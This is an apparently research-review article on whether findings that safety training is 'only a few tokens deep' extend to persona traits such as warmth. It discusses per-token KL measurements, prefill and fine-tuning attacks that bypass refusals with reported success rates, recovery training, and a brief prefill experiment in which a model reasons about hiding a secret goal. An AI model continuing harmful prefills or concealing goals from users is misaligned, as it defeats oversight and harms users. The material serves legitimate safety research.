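# Do token-depth findings from refusal training apply to persona and character traits?

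## What does it mean to say that training is only a few tokens deep?

Shallow alignment is a pattern in which safety training makes a large language model likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, but leaves the probabilities of later words close to what they were before. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named the pattern in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and argued that it explains several known ways of getting around a model's refusals. The simplest is to write the first few words of a harmful answer for the model, which then tends to continue it.

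Refusing is a narrow behaviour. Developers also train models to be warm, candid or curious, and one would expect those traits to show throughout a reply. It is much less clear whether the refusal finding applies to them, because most token-by-token measurements so far concern refusals.

### Tokens and the two stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models, so a few tokens is very little text. Five come to about 17 characters, roughly the length of "I cannot fulfill".

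At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps, a factorisation that the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to an online textbook on post-training, sets out as the basis of modern language modelling:

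$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the reply before it. Because the factors multiply, a single very small factor can make the whole product very small. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which training sets the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and changes nothing else. The full answer then has zero probability, even if the rest of it would follow with certainty once that first token was in place. Such a model looks perfectly safe on ordinary tests.

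Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to understand many characters to write them, and notes that it already works as a rudimentary assistant if the input looks like a dialogue with the assistant's turn left blank. The second stage, alignment tuning, turns the base model into a proper assistant. It usually combines supervised training on example replies, preference optimisation (which favours the better of two replies) and reinforcement learning (which scores the model's own replies). The dialogue template ends with a few marker tokens called the assistant header, and position 1 of the reply is the token right after them.

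A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's reply, which the model must then continue. Anthropic's developer guide *Prefill Claude's response* recommended a harmless use, starting the reply with an opening brace so that the model would skip its preamble and go straight to structured data. Newer Claude models no longer accept prefills, according to Agno's software changelog *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), but anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its replies with any text. Recovery is the model's return to trained behaviour after a prefill or earlier turn that departs from it.

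### Measuring the change at each position

To find where in a reply the tuning acts, researchers feed the same text to the tuned model and the base model and compare their next-token probabilities at every position. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

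In the per-token KL divergence at position $t$, $P$ is the tuned model's next-token probabilities given the text so far, $\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, and $Q$ is the base model's given the same text. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

Take a vocabulary of two candidate tokens. At the first position the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives 0.2 and 0.8:

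$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.354 - 0.208 \approx 1.15 \text{ nats}$$

At some later position the tuned model gives 0.55 and 0.45, and the base model 0.5 and 0.5:

$$0.55\,\ln\frac{0.55}{0.5} + 0.45\,\ln\frac{0.45}{0.5} \approx 0.0524 - 0.0474 \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

The first figure is more than two hundred times the second. In terms of probabilities, the tuned model on geometric average gives the token it picks about three times the probability that the base model would at the first position, and half a percent more at the later position. Token depth is how far into the reply the tuning still alters these probabilities. In shallow alignment, KL is high for the first few tokens and low after that.

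The low part of the curve needs careful reading when the subject is character, because per-token divergences add up. Their sum, averaged over replies that the tuned model generates, equals the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole replies. Three hundred positions at 0.005 nats each make 1.5 nats, more than the single large jump at the start. A slight lean towards kinder wording, kept up for a page, could therefore be a bigger change than a new opening line and still be barely visible on the plot.

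The curve also depends on the text used for the comparison. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers, which the tuned model would almost never produce unaided, so their curve describes how the tuned model behaves once it has already started a harmful answer. Comparing the same two models on the tuned model's own replies would give a different but equally legitimate curve.

The result also depends on which two models are compared. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a defence in which the model writes out an assessment of the request before deciding how to answer, and plots how far an aligned and an unaligned version diverge from each other and from the base model at each token. Both versions differ from the base model from the first token onward, but the gap between the two versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. A character-trained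 model likewise has at least two sensible points of comparison, the base model and the ordinary assistant from before character training, and the curves may look different.

A third problem is averaging. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, uses the common method of averaging the KL at position $k$ over all examples in a dataset. This works for refusals, which come at the same place every time. But a kind remark might come at token 12 in one reply and token 90 in the next, so averaging would turn those sharp local changes into a low, flat line.

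### Traits, personas and character training

A trait is a lasting tendency in how a model responds, such as warmth, candour or curiosity. A persona is the character the model presents, made up of many traits. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a model able to simulate many personas, and that alignment tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They treat this account as provisional and are unsure how complete it is.

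Character training is post-training meant to give the assistant chosen traits without a prompt that asks for them. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, post-training researcher Nathan Lambert compares it with two cheaper methods, prompting (telling the model how to act) and steering (adding a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs). Character training instead changes the model's weights. Lambert says prompting works surprisingly well but is unstable.

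*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open version of the method and describes its effect as a change more of manner than of content. In its opening example, a user asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, declines in one short sentence. The sarcastic version teases the user about wanting to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring version gently suggests healthier approaches, and the poetic version mentions rivers carving stone. All of them decline, so a test that recorded only whether the model refused would find no difference between these characters. A test of only the first three words might miss most of the difference.

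### Four things called depth

"Depth" has at least four meanings in this literature, and a result about one of them settles little about the others.

Position in the reply is the meaning used so far. It is the only one that "a few tokens deep" refers to.

Depth can also mean the layer of the network. A model passes every token through a stack of layers, and researchers train probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations at one layer, to find where a trait becomes detectable. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that information about the personality of the coming response rises quickly at around layers 5 to 12 in most of the models it examined and levels off in the upper layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) found that the Big Five, psychology's standard five dimensions of personality, could be read much earlier,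 by about a fifth of the way up the stack. The gap may exist because the first study probed the personality of a response, while the second probed personality concepts as questionnaires define them. The model runs every layer for every token, so a trait that sits in late layers can still show in the first word.

In work on character, depth mostly means resistance to pressure. Maiya and colleagues call this "depth of character". They test it by adding an instruction to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then using a classifier to check whether the persona is still recognisable. This test reveals almost nothing about token depth, because the pressure comes before the reply starts and the model still writes its own first words. A model whose training had changed only the first ten tokens could pass if an opening in character led it to continue in character.

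Finally, transfer is how far a behaviour extends beyond the setting in which it was trained. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reviews cases where behaviours spread from one training context to many others, and cases where a training prompt that describes a trait can make it rarer elsewhere. After earlier studies found that the same personality prompt can be expressed quite differently in different contexts, *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) placed language-model agents in small talk, negotiation, survival planning and empathetic dialogue to see how the expression of a personality shifts with the situation.

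A sarcastic persona that comes from a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) can have transfer but lack resistance. It reaches any subject the user brings up, but when Maiya and colleagues told models with such prompts to stop playing a role, the models often fell back into the tone of a generic helpful assistant.

Work on facts shows the same split, with cleaner measurements. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false beliefs in a model, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. They scored each belief separately on generality, on robustness to challenge and on whether its internal representation resembled that of a true statement. Models that got the false fact from a prompt applied it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and reasoned from it several steps away, but they often gave it up when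 challenged directly. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents produced beliefs that mostly survived, except where the fact was absurd. None of the three scores involves position in the reply, so they measure depth in other senses but not token depth.

### Two intuitions about warmth

If a developer has trained a model to be warm, and someone prefills its reply with a cold sentence, will the rest of the reply be cold too?

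One intuition is that the first few tokens of a reply can help set its whole character, just as a harmful opening leads to a harmful answer. A language model continues text, and a cold first sentence is evidence that a cold speaker is talking. Marks and colleagues reason that once a reply opens compliantly, the most likely inference is that the Assistant is complying, and the text continues accordingly. A pair of examples in Anthropic's prefill guide fits this idea. In the first, fifty turns into a role-play, Claude answers a question about a muddy shoe with "As an AI assistant". In the second, which the guide labels as using role prompting, the reply is prefilled with Sherlock Holmes's name in brackets, and Claude delivers a long run of deduction addressed to Watson. These are illustrations, not experiments, and the role prompt may explain part of the result.

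Marks and colleagues prefilled the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4 with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model said the goal was making paperclips, reasoned about keeping it hidden, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. Perhaps the usual Assistant had returned by then. But a character hiding a goal would also have given a harmless answer, so we cannot tell from this case whether the prefill was still influencing the model.

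The other intuition is that training warmth should affect more of the reply than training refusals does. Refusals open with a few stock phrases, especially "I cannot", so training can go a long way just by making those phrases likely. Warmth has no such phrase. It depends on choices throughout the reply, such as which worry to address first, how to word a correction, and whether to end with a question. If no stock opening is enough to make a reply warm, training has to change those choices, and the KL divergence should be lower than for refusals but spread over more tokens. However, a trait may have a stock opening after all. A model that learned to start every reply with "What a lovely question" would satisfy a careless grader, but its warmth would be only a few tokens deep, as refusals are.

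Saying that a change is confined to early tokens is different from saying that it is simple or fragile. A habit of ending each reply with a line of verse would be a very simple change, but it would appear at the end of the reply. A change at the first token might be very hard to train away.

The two intuitions do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is about recovery and the second is about where the training acts. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a warm word from 0.50 to 0.55 at each position in an ordinary reply, and from 0.05 to 0.06 at each position after a cold opening. The training then acts at every position, but the model still follows a cold opening with a cold reply.

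## What did the refusal studies measure?

Refusal studies have measured where in a reply the training acts and whether the model recovers from a bad start. Most of this work builds on Qi and colleagues, who studied two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT. They could compare each model directly with its base model, which the developer had also released. The harmful requests came from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 instructions covering 11 kinds of harmful use. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the percentages exclude vague or partly harmful answers.

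### How much a stock opening does

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and the Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. To test how much of the models' safety came from these opening words, Qi and colleagues made base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with a refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without this constraint, and to 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

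The exact wording of the prefill affected how often the replies were harmful. When the prefill was only "I apologize", 14.4% of the Llama base model's replies and 14.1% of the Gemma base model's were still harmful. Presumably a model can apologize, add a warning and then answer anyway, which is hard to do after "but I cannot".

This makes sense because a base model learns in pretraining that people who write that they cannot help seldom go on to help. Safety training could therefore just make such a phrase likely, which Qi and colleagues call a shortcut. The prefill experiment shows that this shortcut would work. To find out whether real safety training relies on it, they measured per-token KL.

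### The KL curve and the text it runs along

Qi and colleagues compared each tuned model with its base model on harmful answers to the 330 instructions. The tuned models would almost never write such answers, so the researchers generated them with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then fed each answer to both models and computed $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \parallel \pi_{\text{base}})$ at every position. In both the Llama pair and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, which they describe as the tuning spending most of its KL "budget" on the opening.

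Such harmful answers are off-policy text for the tuned models, unlike on-policy text, which a model writes on its own. The curve therefore does not show which parts of an ordinary refusal differ from what the base model would have written. The divergence between the two models' whole replies is a sum over positions, each weighted by how often the tuned model reaches it, so positions inside a harmful answer add almost nothing.

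The prefill experiment gives a hint about the on-policy curve. The Llama base model continues "I apologize, but I cannot" safely about 98% of the time, so the two models probably agree fairly well after the opening of a refusal too. "Safe" is a coarse category, though. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat declines to explain how to break into a house in a 325-token reply. The base model might decline in two curt sentences, or without the remarks on ethics, and the grader would count all of these replies as equally safe. These differences hardly matter in a study of refusals, but they would matter in a study of character.

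*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses the on-policy design. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, writes a complete safe reply to a harmful question, and the researchers compare its token probabilities with the base model's at each step. The researchers wanted to find the tokens the tuned model relies on most, so their main plot ranks the ten tokens with the largest gaps. The plot does not show how the gap changes over the reply, although the same data could be used to show this.

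The effects of token and position can also be confused. If a word has high KL divergence wherever it appears and usually appears early, it will raise the average divergence at early positions even if position itself has no effect. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two effects. It compares a reasoning model given special context before the prompt with the same model without that context, over the first 512 positions of 500 answers the model wrote before its safety training. For each common token, it subtracts the average KL at the positions where the token occurs from the token's own average. If "however" averaged 0.8 nats and its positions averaged 0.3, the remaining 0.5 would be attributed to the word. Kind words can appear anywhere in a reply, so a study of warmth would need this correction even more than a study of refusals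 does.

There is some evidence that safety training changes more than refusal phrases. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts, at each position, how many tokens in the vocabulary still have a higher probability under the base model than under the tuned one. The counts were higher at every position on harmful prompts with adversarial openings than on ordinary instructions, and the pattern over positions was consistent with the KL finding. The tokens included harmless stylistic and structural words, which suggests that training had partly shifted how the model writes in general. I would not rely heavily on this result, because a count gives a tiny gap the same weight as a large one. The comparison also pairs a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 instruct model, so some of the difference may come from the version change.

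### Starting a tuned model on a harmful answer

On the shallow account, the tuned model should behave badly once its response is past the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the first tokens of harmful answers and letting Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. Its harmful rate was close to zero without a prefill, 42.1% with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

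The share of replies that GPT-4 gave the top harm score of 5 rises mostly within the first five harmful tokens and hardly changes after 20. Even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the replies scored below 5. Some of these may be late refusals, which would mean that the training has some effect past the opening, and others may just be poor answers, but the percentages don't separate the two.

Two other kinds of attack gave similar results. One searches for extra input text that makes a compliant opening likely, and succeeded on 36.5% of the HEx-PHI instructions. The other varies the settings used to sample tokens, and succeeded on 54.9%. Qi and colleagues argue that both work by getting the model to open with something other than a refusal, though neither writes any of the reply for it.

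Refusal was also easy to train away. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the harmful rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, as was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models. This time the researchers computed the divergence on replies the fine-tuned model had written, so its concentration at the start is not just an artefact of using text from GPT-3.5-Turbo. However, those replies were still harmful ones that the original model would have avoided.

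### Protecting the first five tokens

If the early tokens carry the refusal behaviour, then holding them in place during later fine-tuning should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tried this with a modified training loss. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, it multiplies the gradient at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\left[\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]\right)$$

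where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{tuned}}$ is the original safety-trained model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model as fine-tuning changes it, and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the loss holds position $t$. At the start the two models are identical and every weight is 1. Suppose fine-tuning has made some training token about 7.4 times as likely as it was, a difference of 2 nats. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value for positions 2 to 5, the weight has dropped to about 0.04 and learning at that position has nearly stopped. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value after position 5, the weight is still 0.90. (The first token had an intermediate value, 0.5.)

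After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time with the standard loss and 4.6% with the modified one. For Gemma the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. Llama could still learn ordinary tasks with the modified loss. After fine-tuning on a dataset of dialogue summaries, it scored 51.7 on summary quality with the standard loss and 50.1 with the modified one. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4% with the standard loss, but only to 3.2% with the modified one.

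I think this experiment is underrated as evidence that a "shallow" change need not be fragile. The refusal behaviour was as confined to the opening tokens as before, but it survived fine-tuning that had otherwise destroyed it. Whether such a change is fragile depends partly on what later training does to those tokens.

### Teaching the model to recover

The other remedy was to train the model to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. Qi and colleagues built 256 sets of a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model learned to refuse immediately. In the other half, it saw the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there, even in the middle of a sentence. They note that the resulting text is incoherent and that human annotators would be unlikely to write it. To keep the model's other behaviour the same,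 they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier replies.

The table gives the percentage of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised input text, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
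| Optimised input text, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The KL values on the harmful answers also became much higher at later positions. General helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model on the AlpacaEval benchmark going from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the refusals, although in several cases less completely than before.

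At least in this model, refusal training reached as deep as its examples did, so its shallowness is not a fixed property of refusals. All the prefills in the table are shorter than the 100 tokens that the recovery examples covered, so the table doesn't show how the model would do with longer ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested prefills from tens to thousands of tokens long and found that models with recovery training refused steadily less often as the prefills got longer. At 500 tokens, they refused only about 40% of the time. A recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B did somewhat better, refusing between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time depending on the dataset, while the ordinary version never refused more than 1.3% of the time.

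These figures are not directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal keywords in the next 50 tokens, so a vague, harmless continuation would count as a failure in their test but probably as a success under the GPT-4 grader. Still, the fall with depth within Zhang and colleagues' own results is hard to dismiss.

### Methods that spread the change over later positions

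Recovery examples explicitly teach a model to refuse late in a reply, but some newer methods change later positions without them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. The method sorts the pairs from easy to hard, according to whether the model's own answer before training is closer to the safe reply or the unsafe one. It then trains the model in three stages, measuring the changes in each stage against the model from the previous stage.

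To measure depth, they fed unsafe replies to the model before and after training and recorded how much less likely each token had become:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Over positions 20 to 100, this suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. With natural logarithms, this means each unsafe token was, on geometric average, about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the staged method.

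The figure for standard DPO is the surprising one, since a purely shallow change would leave almost no suppression that far into the reply. The loss probably explains part of it, because DPO lowers the probability of the whole unsafe reply, and a reduction at any token helps with that. Kumar and colleagues also started from "abliterated" models, which are assistants with their refusal behaviour removed, rather than from plain base models as in Qi and colleagues' comparison. They measured on held-out replies drawn from the same data as the training set.

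Suppression and KL divergence can also differ greatly. Suppose training lowers the probability of one unsafe token from 0.02 to 0.0005 and spreads the difference across all other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. The suppression is 3.7 nats, but the KL divergence at that position is only about 0.018 nats, because the token was unlikely both before and after training. A model could therefore look deep on Kumar and colleagues' plot and shallow on Qi and colleagues'.

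Behaviour also improved, but much less than suppression did. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 41.6% with standard DPO to 29.1% with the staged method on Llama-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B, and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B. Evidently, a model can still write other unsafe sentences after a very large drop in the probability of particular ones.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before its answer, to assess a request, identify its intent, justify a verdict and then refuse with a safe alternative. Their KL curve stays high across the reply on safety data and low on general data. They take this as a sign of a deep and lasting change. It may be, but the format of the reply can also produce this pattern, because a model that has learned to write a long new kind of preamble will show a long stretch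 of high KL whether or not it has become better at recovering from a bad start. The divergence in *ShallowDefend* likewise follows the assessment that the model writes before its decision.

### Harm stays readable deep inside a reply

Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that a tuned model 500 tokens into a harmful answer still represents the fact that the answer is harmful, but doesn't act on it. They stopped benign and harmful replies at 25-token intervals, inserted the assistant header, and read the model's internal activations at the header tokens. A linear classifier trained on those activations separated harmful from benign replies with over 99.5% accuracy. Reading the activations at the last ordinary token of the reply worked much less well. In tests with prefills up to 2,500 tokens long, the classifier at the header still caught nearly all harmful replies.

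When Zhang and colleagues let models keep writing after the inserted header, most well-aligned models broke off and refused, without any further training. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, refused less than 25% of the time after an ordinary 100-token prefill, but over 95% of the time with the header inserted, even after 500 tokens. These refusals are more telling than high accuracy, which would mean little on its own because almost any text classifier can easily recognise 500 tokens of harmful instructions.

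This can be read in favour of either side. The information needed for refusing is clearly present late in the reply, and it can drive behaviour. But the header marks the start of a turn, so inserting it gives the model a second beginning, which is where shallow training would have taught it to refuse. In DeepSeek's models, the classifier detected harm almost perfectly, but inserting the header produced fewer refusals, so a model can carry the information without being disposed to act on it.

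A low KL late in the reply is compatible with all of this, since KL only compares next-token probabilities. With a trait, a model might similarly continue a cold opening coldly while still representing the tone internally as out of character.

### Tests of current models

Prefill weaknesses persist in models newer than those Qi and colleagues tested. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 recent open-weight models from six providers and found all of them affected, though some reasoning models were more robust. Among closed models, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures but is slightly more susceptible to prefills.

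These tests measure recovery and do not include a KL curve. Computing one requires the full next-token probabilities of both the tuned model and its base model, which outsiders do not have for closed models. The detailed evidence about where safety training acts therefore comes mostly from open models of around 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it seems uncertain how far that evidence applies to the largest systems.

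Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5 also reports a slight rise in "wet blanket" replies, which have an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. These replies are a failure of character rather than of refusal, and the assessment counts them separately from the prefill results. A test combining prefill and tone would begin the reply to a harmless question with a discouraging sentence and check whether the tone recovers.

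## Does alignment tuning in general change only a few tokens?

Refusals are a small part of what alignment tuning teaches a model. It also teaches the model to answer a question instead of following it with more questions, to organise the answer, and to sound like an assistant. Researchers who compared base and tuned models on ordinary questions found that, as with refusals, the models differ most at the start of the reply. But many of the differences come later, mostly at words that carry style more than information, and a trait such as warmth depends heavily on these words.

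### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of this work starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If it is right, a small number of examples should be enough to tune a model.

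To test this, they trained a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 prompts and replies, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the others. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the April 2023 versions of commercial assistants on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude and 58% with Google's Bard.

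The examples also taught LIMA a manner of answering. The team wrote its answers in a uniform tone, with many acknowledging the question before answering it, and removed Stack Exchange answers written in the first person. LIMA picked up this manner easily but learned refusals less well. The training set had only 13 prompts with some degree of toxicity or malice, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

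The hypothesis is about what tuning teaches, not where in a response its effects appear. The hand-written answers in the training set averaged 334 tokens, so they gave the model examples of the assistant's tone well past the opening.

### Ranking the tuned model's words under the base model

LIMA's success is indirect evidence, because a model can learn a great deal from 1,000 examples. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the change directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's text so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. A position is unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

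For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and the remaining 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. They put the shifted share at 5–7% for all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their own Llama-2 figures. The low share does not seem to depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback, since Llama-2-7B-Chat had gone through it and the other two tuned models had only supervised training.

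The paper's main example is a question about the smallest breed of dog. The word "Chihuahua" and the facts about its weight and length fall at unshifted positions. The base model can write the rest of the answer if its reply starts with "Thank you for asking! The".

The shifted tokens are mostly of a few recognisable kinds:

- greetings and courtesies, such as "Hello", "Thank", "glad", "Please" and the start of "Great question"
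- words that set up a list, such as "Here", "including" and the number 1
- hedges and refusals, such as "However", "Instead", "sorry" and "cannot"
- closing moves, such as the first piece of "Remember", which leads into a reminder at the end, and invitations to ask more.

The shift also fades over the reply. Averaged over the 1,000 questions, the KL divergence between the two models falls with position. The base model's probability for the tuned model's token rises, in places to nearly 1 by the end. Soon after position 5, that token's average rank in the base model's predictions is better than fifth.

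Lin and colleagues' curve, unlike the refusal curve, runs along replies that the tuned model wrote itself. The divergence is concentrated early in both.

The ranking method has two weaknesses for studying character. First, it does not detect when tuning makes the base model's first-choice word more likely. Second, the base model ranks each word given the tuned model's preceding text, so after two warm sentences it will rank warm words higher. A warm word at position 80 can therefore count as unshifted even though the base model, writing the whole reply itself, would have written a curt one without that word.

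### Few positions, or few kinds of token

Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning matters more for early tokens and that it mainly concerns stylistic tokens. These are different claims. Tuning that only added "Great question!" to the start of every reply would change the text at a few positions. If tuning instead made a model thank the user, soften its corrections and close with encouragement, it would change only a few kinds of token, but the changes would appear throughout the reply.

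Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that ordinary tuning is closer to the second case. Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to their questions averaged 247 words. A word takes at least one token, so a 7.8% share means roughly 19 or more shifted tokens in a reply of that length. At most five of those can be among the first five tokens, so roughly 14 or more come later.

The rate at which tuning shifts tokens can fall sharply after the first position even when most of the shifted tokens come later. Suppose tuning shifts the first token in 60% of replies and each later token in 5%. The rate is then twelve times as high at the first position as at any other. But a 200-token reply contains on average 0.6 shifted tokens at the first position and about 10 over the remaining 199, so about 94% of the shifted tokens come after the first.

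Much of warmth comes from stylistic tokens, since thanking, softening and encouraging all use the sort of words on Lin and colleagues' list. The superficial alignment hypothesis may therefore hold for warmth. A base model has been trained on plenty of kind writing, and tuning may only make it more likely to write that way. Even then, the warmth need not end after the opening.

Some changes from tuning are harder to describe as style. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) found that tuning suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful content and produces longer replies, each combining information that the base model would have spread over several replies. A token-by-token ranking could easily miss this, because each further item in a list may be a likely continuation for the base model given the list so far, even though on its own it would have stopped after one.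 The ranking could miss a candid remark about a drawback in the same way.

### Getting the style from a prompt

If tuning mostly supplies a style, a prompt might supply it instead. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which gives a base model a description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total, followed by the user's question. They wrote the example answers in the style of a chat assistant. One answer greets the user, lists renewable energy sources with a short explanation of each, and ends by inviting more questions. The plain version of that answer is just a list.

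GPT-4 then graded the replies from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and ChatGPT graded safety. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. Engagement is the criterion closest to warmth.

| Model and prompt | Engagement | Average of all criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.23 | 3.18 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.65 | 4.33 |
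| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.70 | 4.47 |

Plain examples hardly improved engagement, but URIAL raised it almost to the tuned model's level. Some of that gain may come from the description in the prompt, which explicitly asks for an engaging tone. On stronger base models, URIAL did better than tuning, averaging 4.63 against 4.44 on Mistral-7B and 4.74 against 4.67 on Llama-2-70B.

This is good evidence that base models can already write in the assistant's manner, but not evidence about token depth, because the examples stay in the model's context at every step and can influence the last sentence as directly as the first.

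A prompt also does not replace everything that tuning teaches. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act over many steps. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) reports later tests on Llama-2-7B. URIAL raised accuracy on GSM, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat model scored 23.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, URIAL reached 41% and the chat model 68%. A prompt seems to reproduce tone better than it reproduces the other effects of tuning.

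### What a new output head can recover

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much of alignment tuning is superficial, and needed a definition that they could test. A model's last layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final matrix, the output head, turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They froze the layers of a Llama-2 base model and trained only an addition to its output head, so that the scores became

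$$\hat{l}_t = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t)$$

where $f_b(x_t)$ is the base model's hidden state at step $t$, $W_b$ is its original output head and $\Delta W$ is the addition. They trained $\Delta W$ to bring the next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the chat model. The addition can change which word the model picks, given what the base model has already worked out. It cannot change how the model combines information from earlier tokens. Whatever the new head recovers, Chen and colleagues count as superficial.

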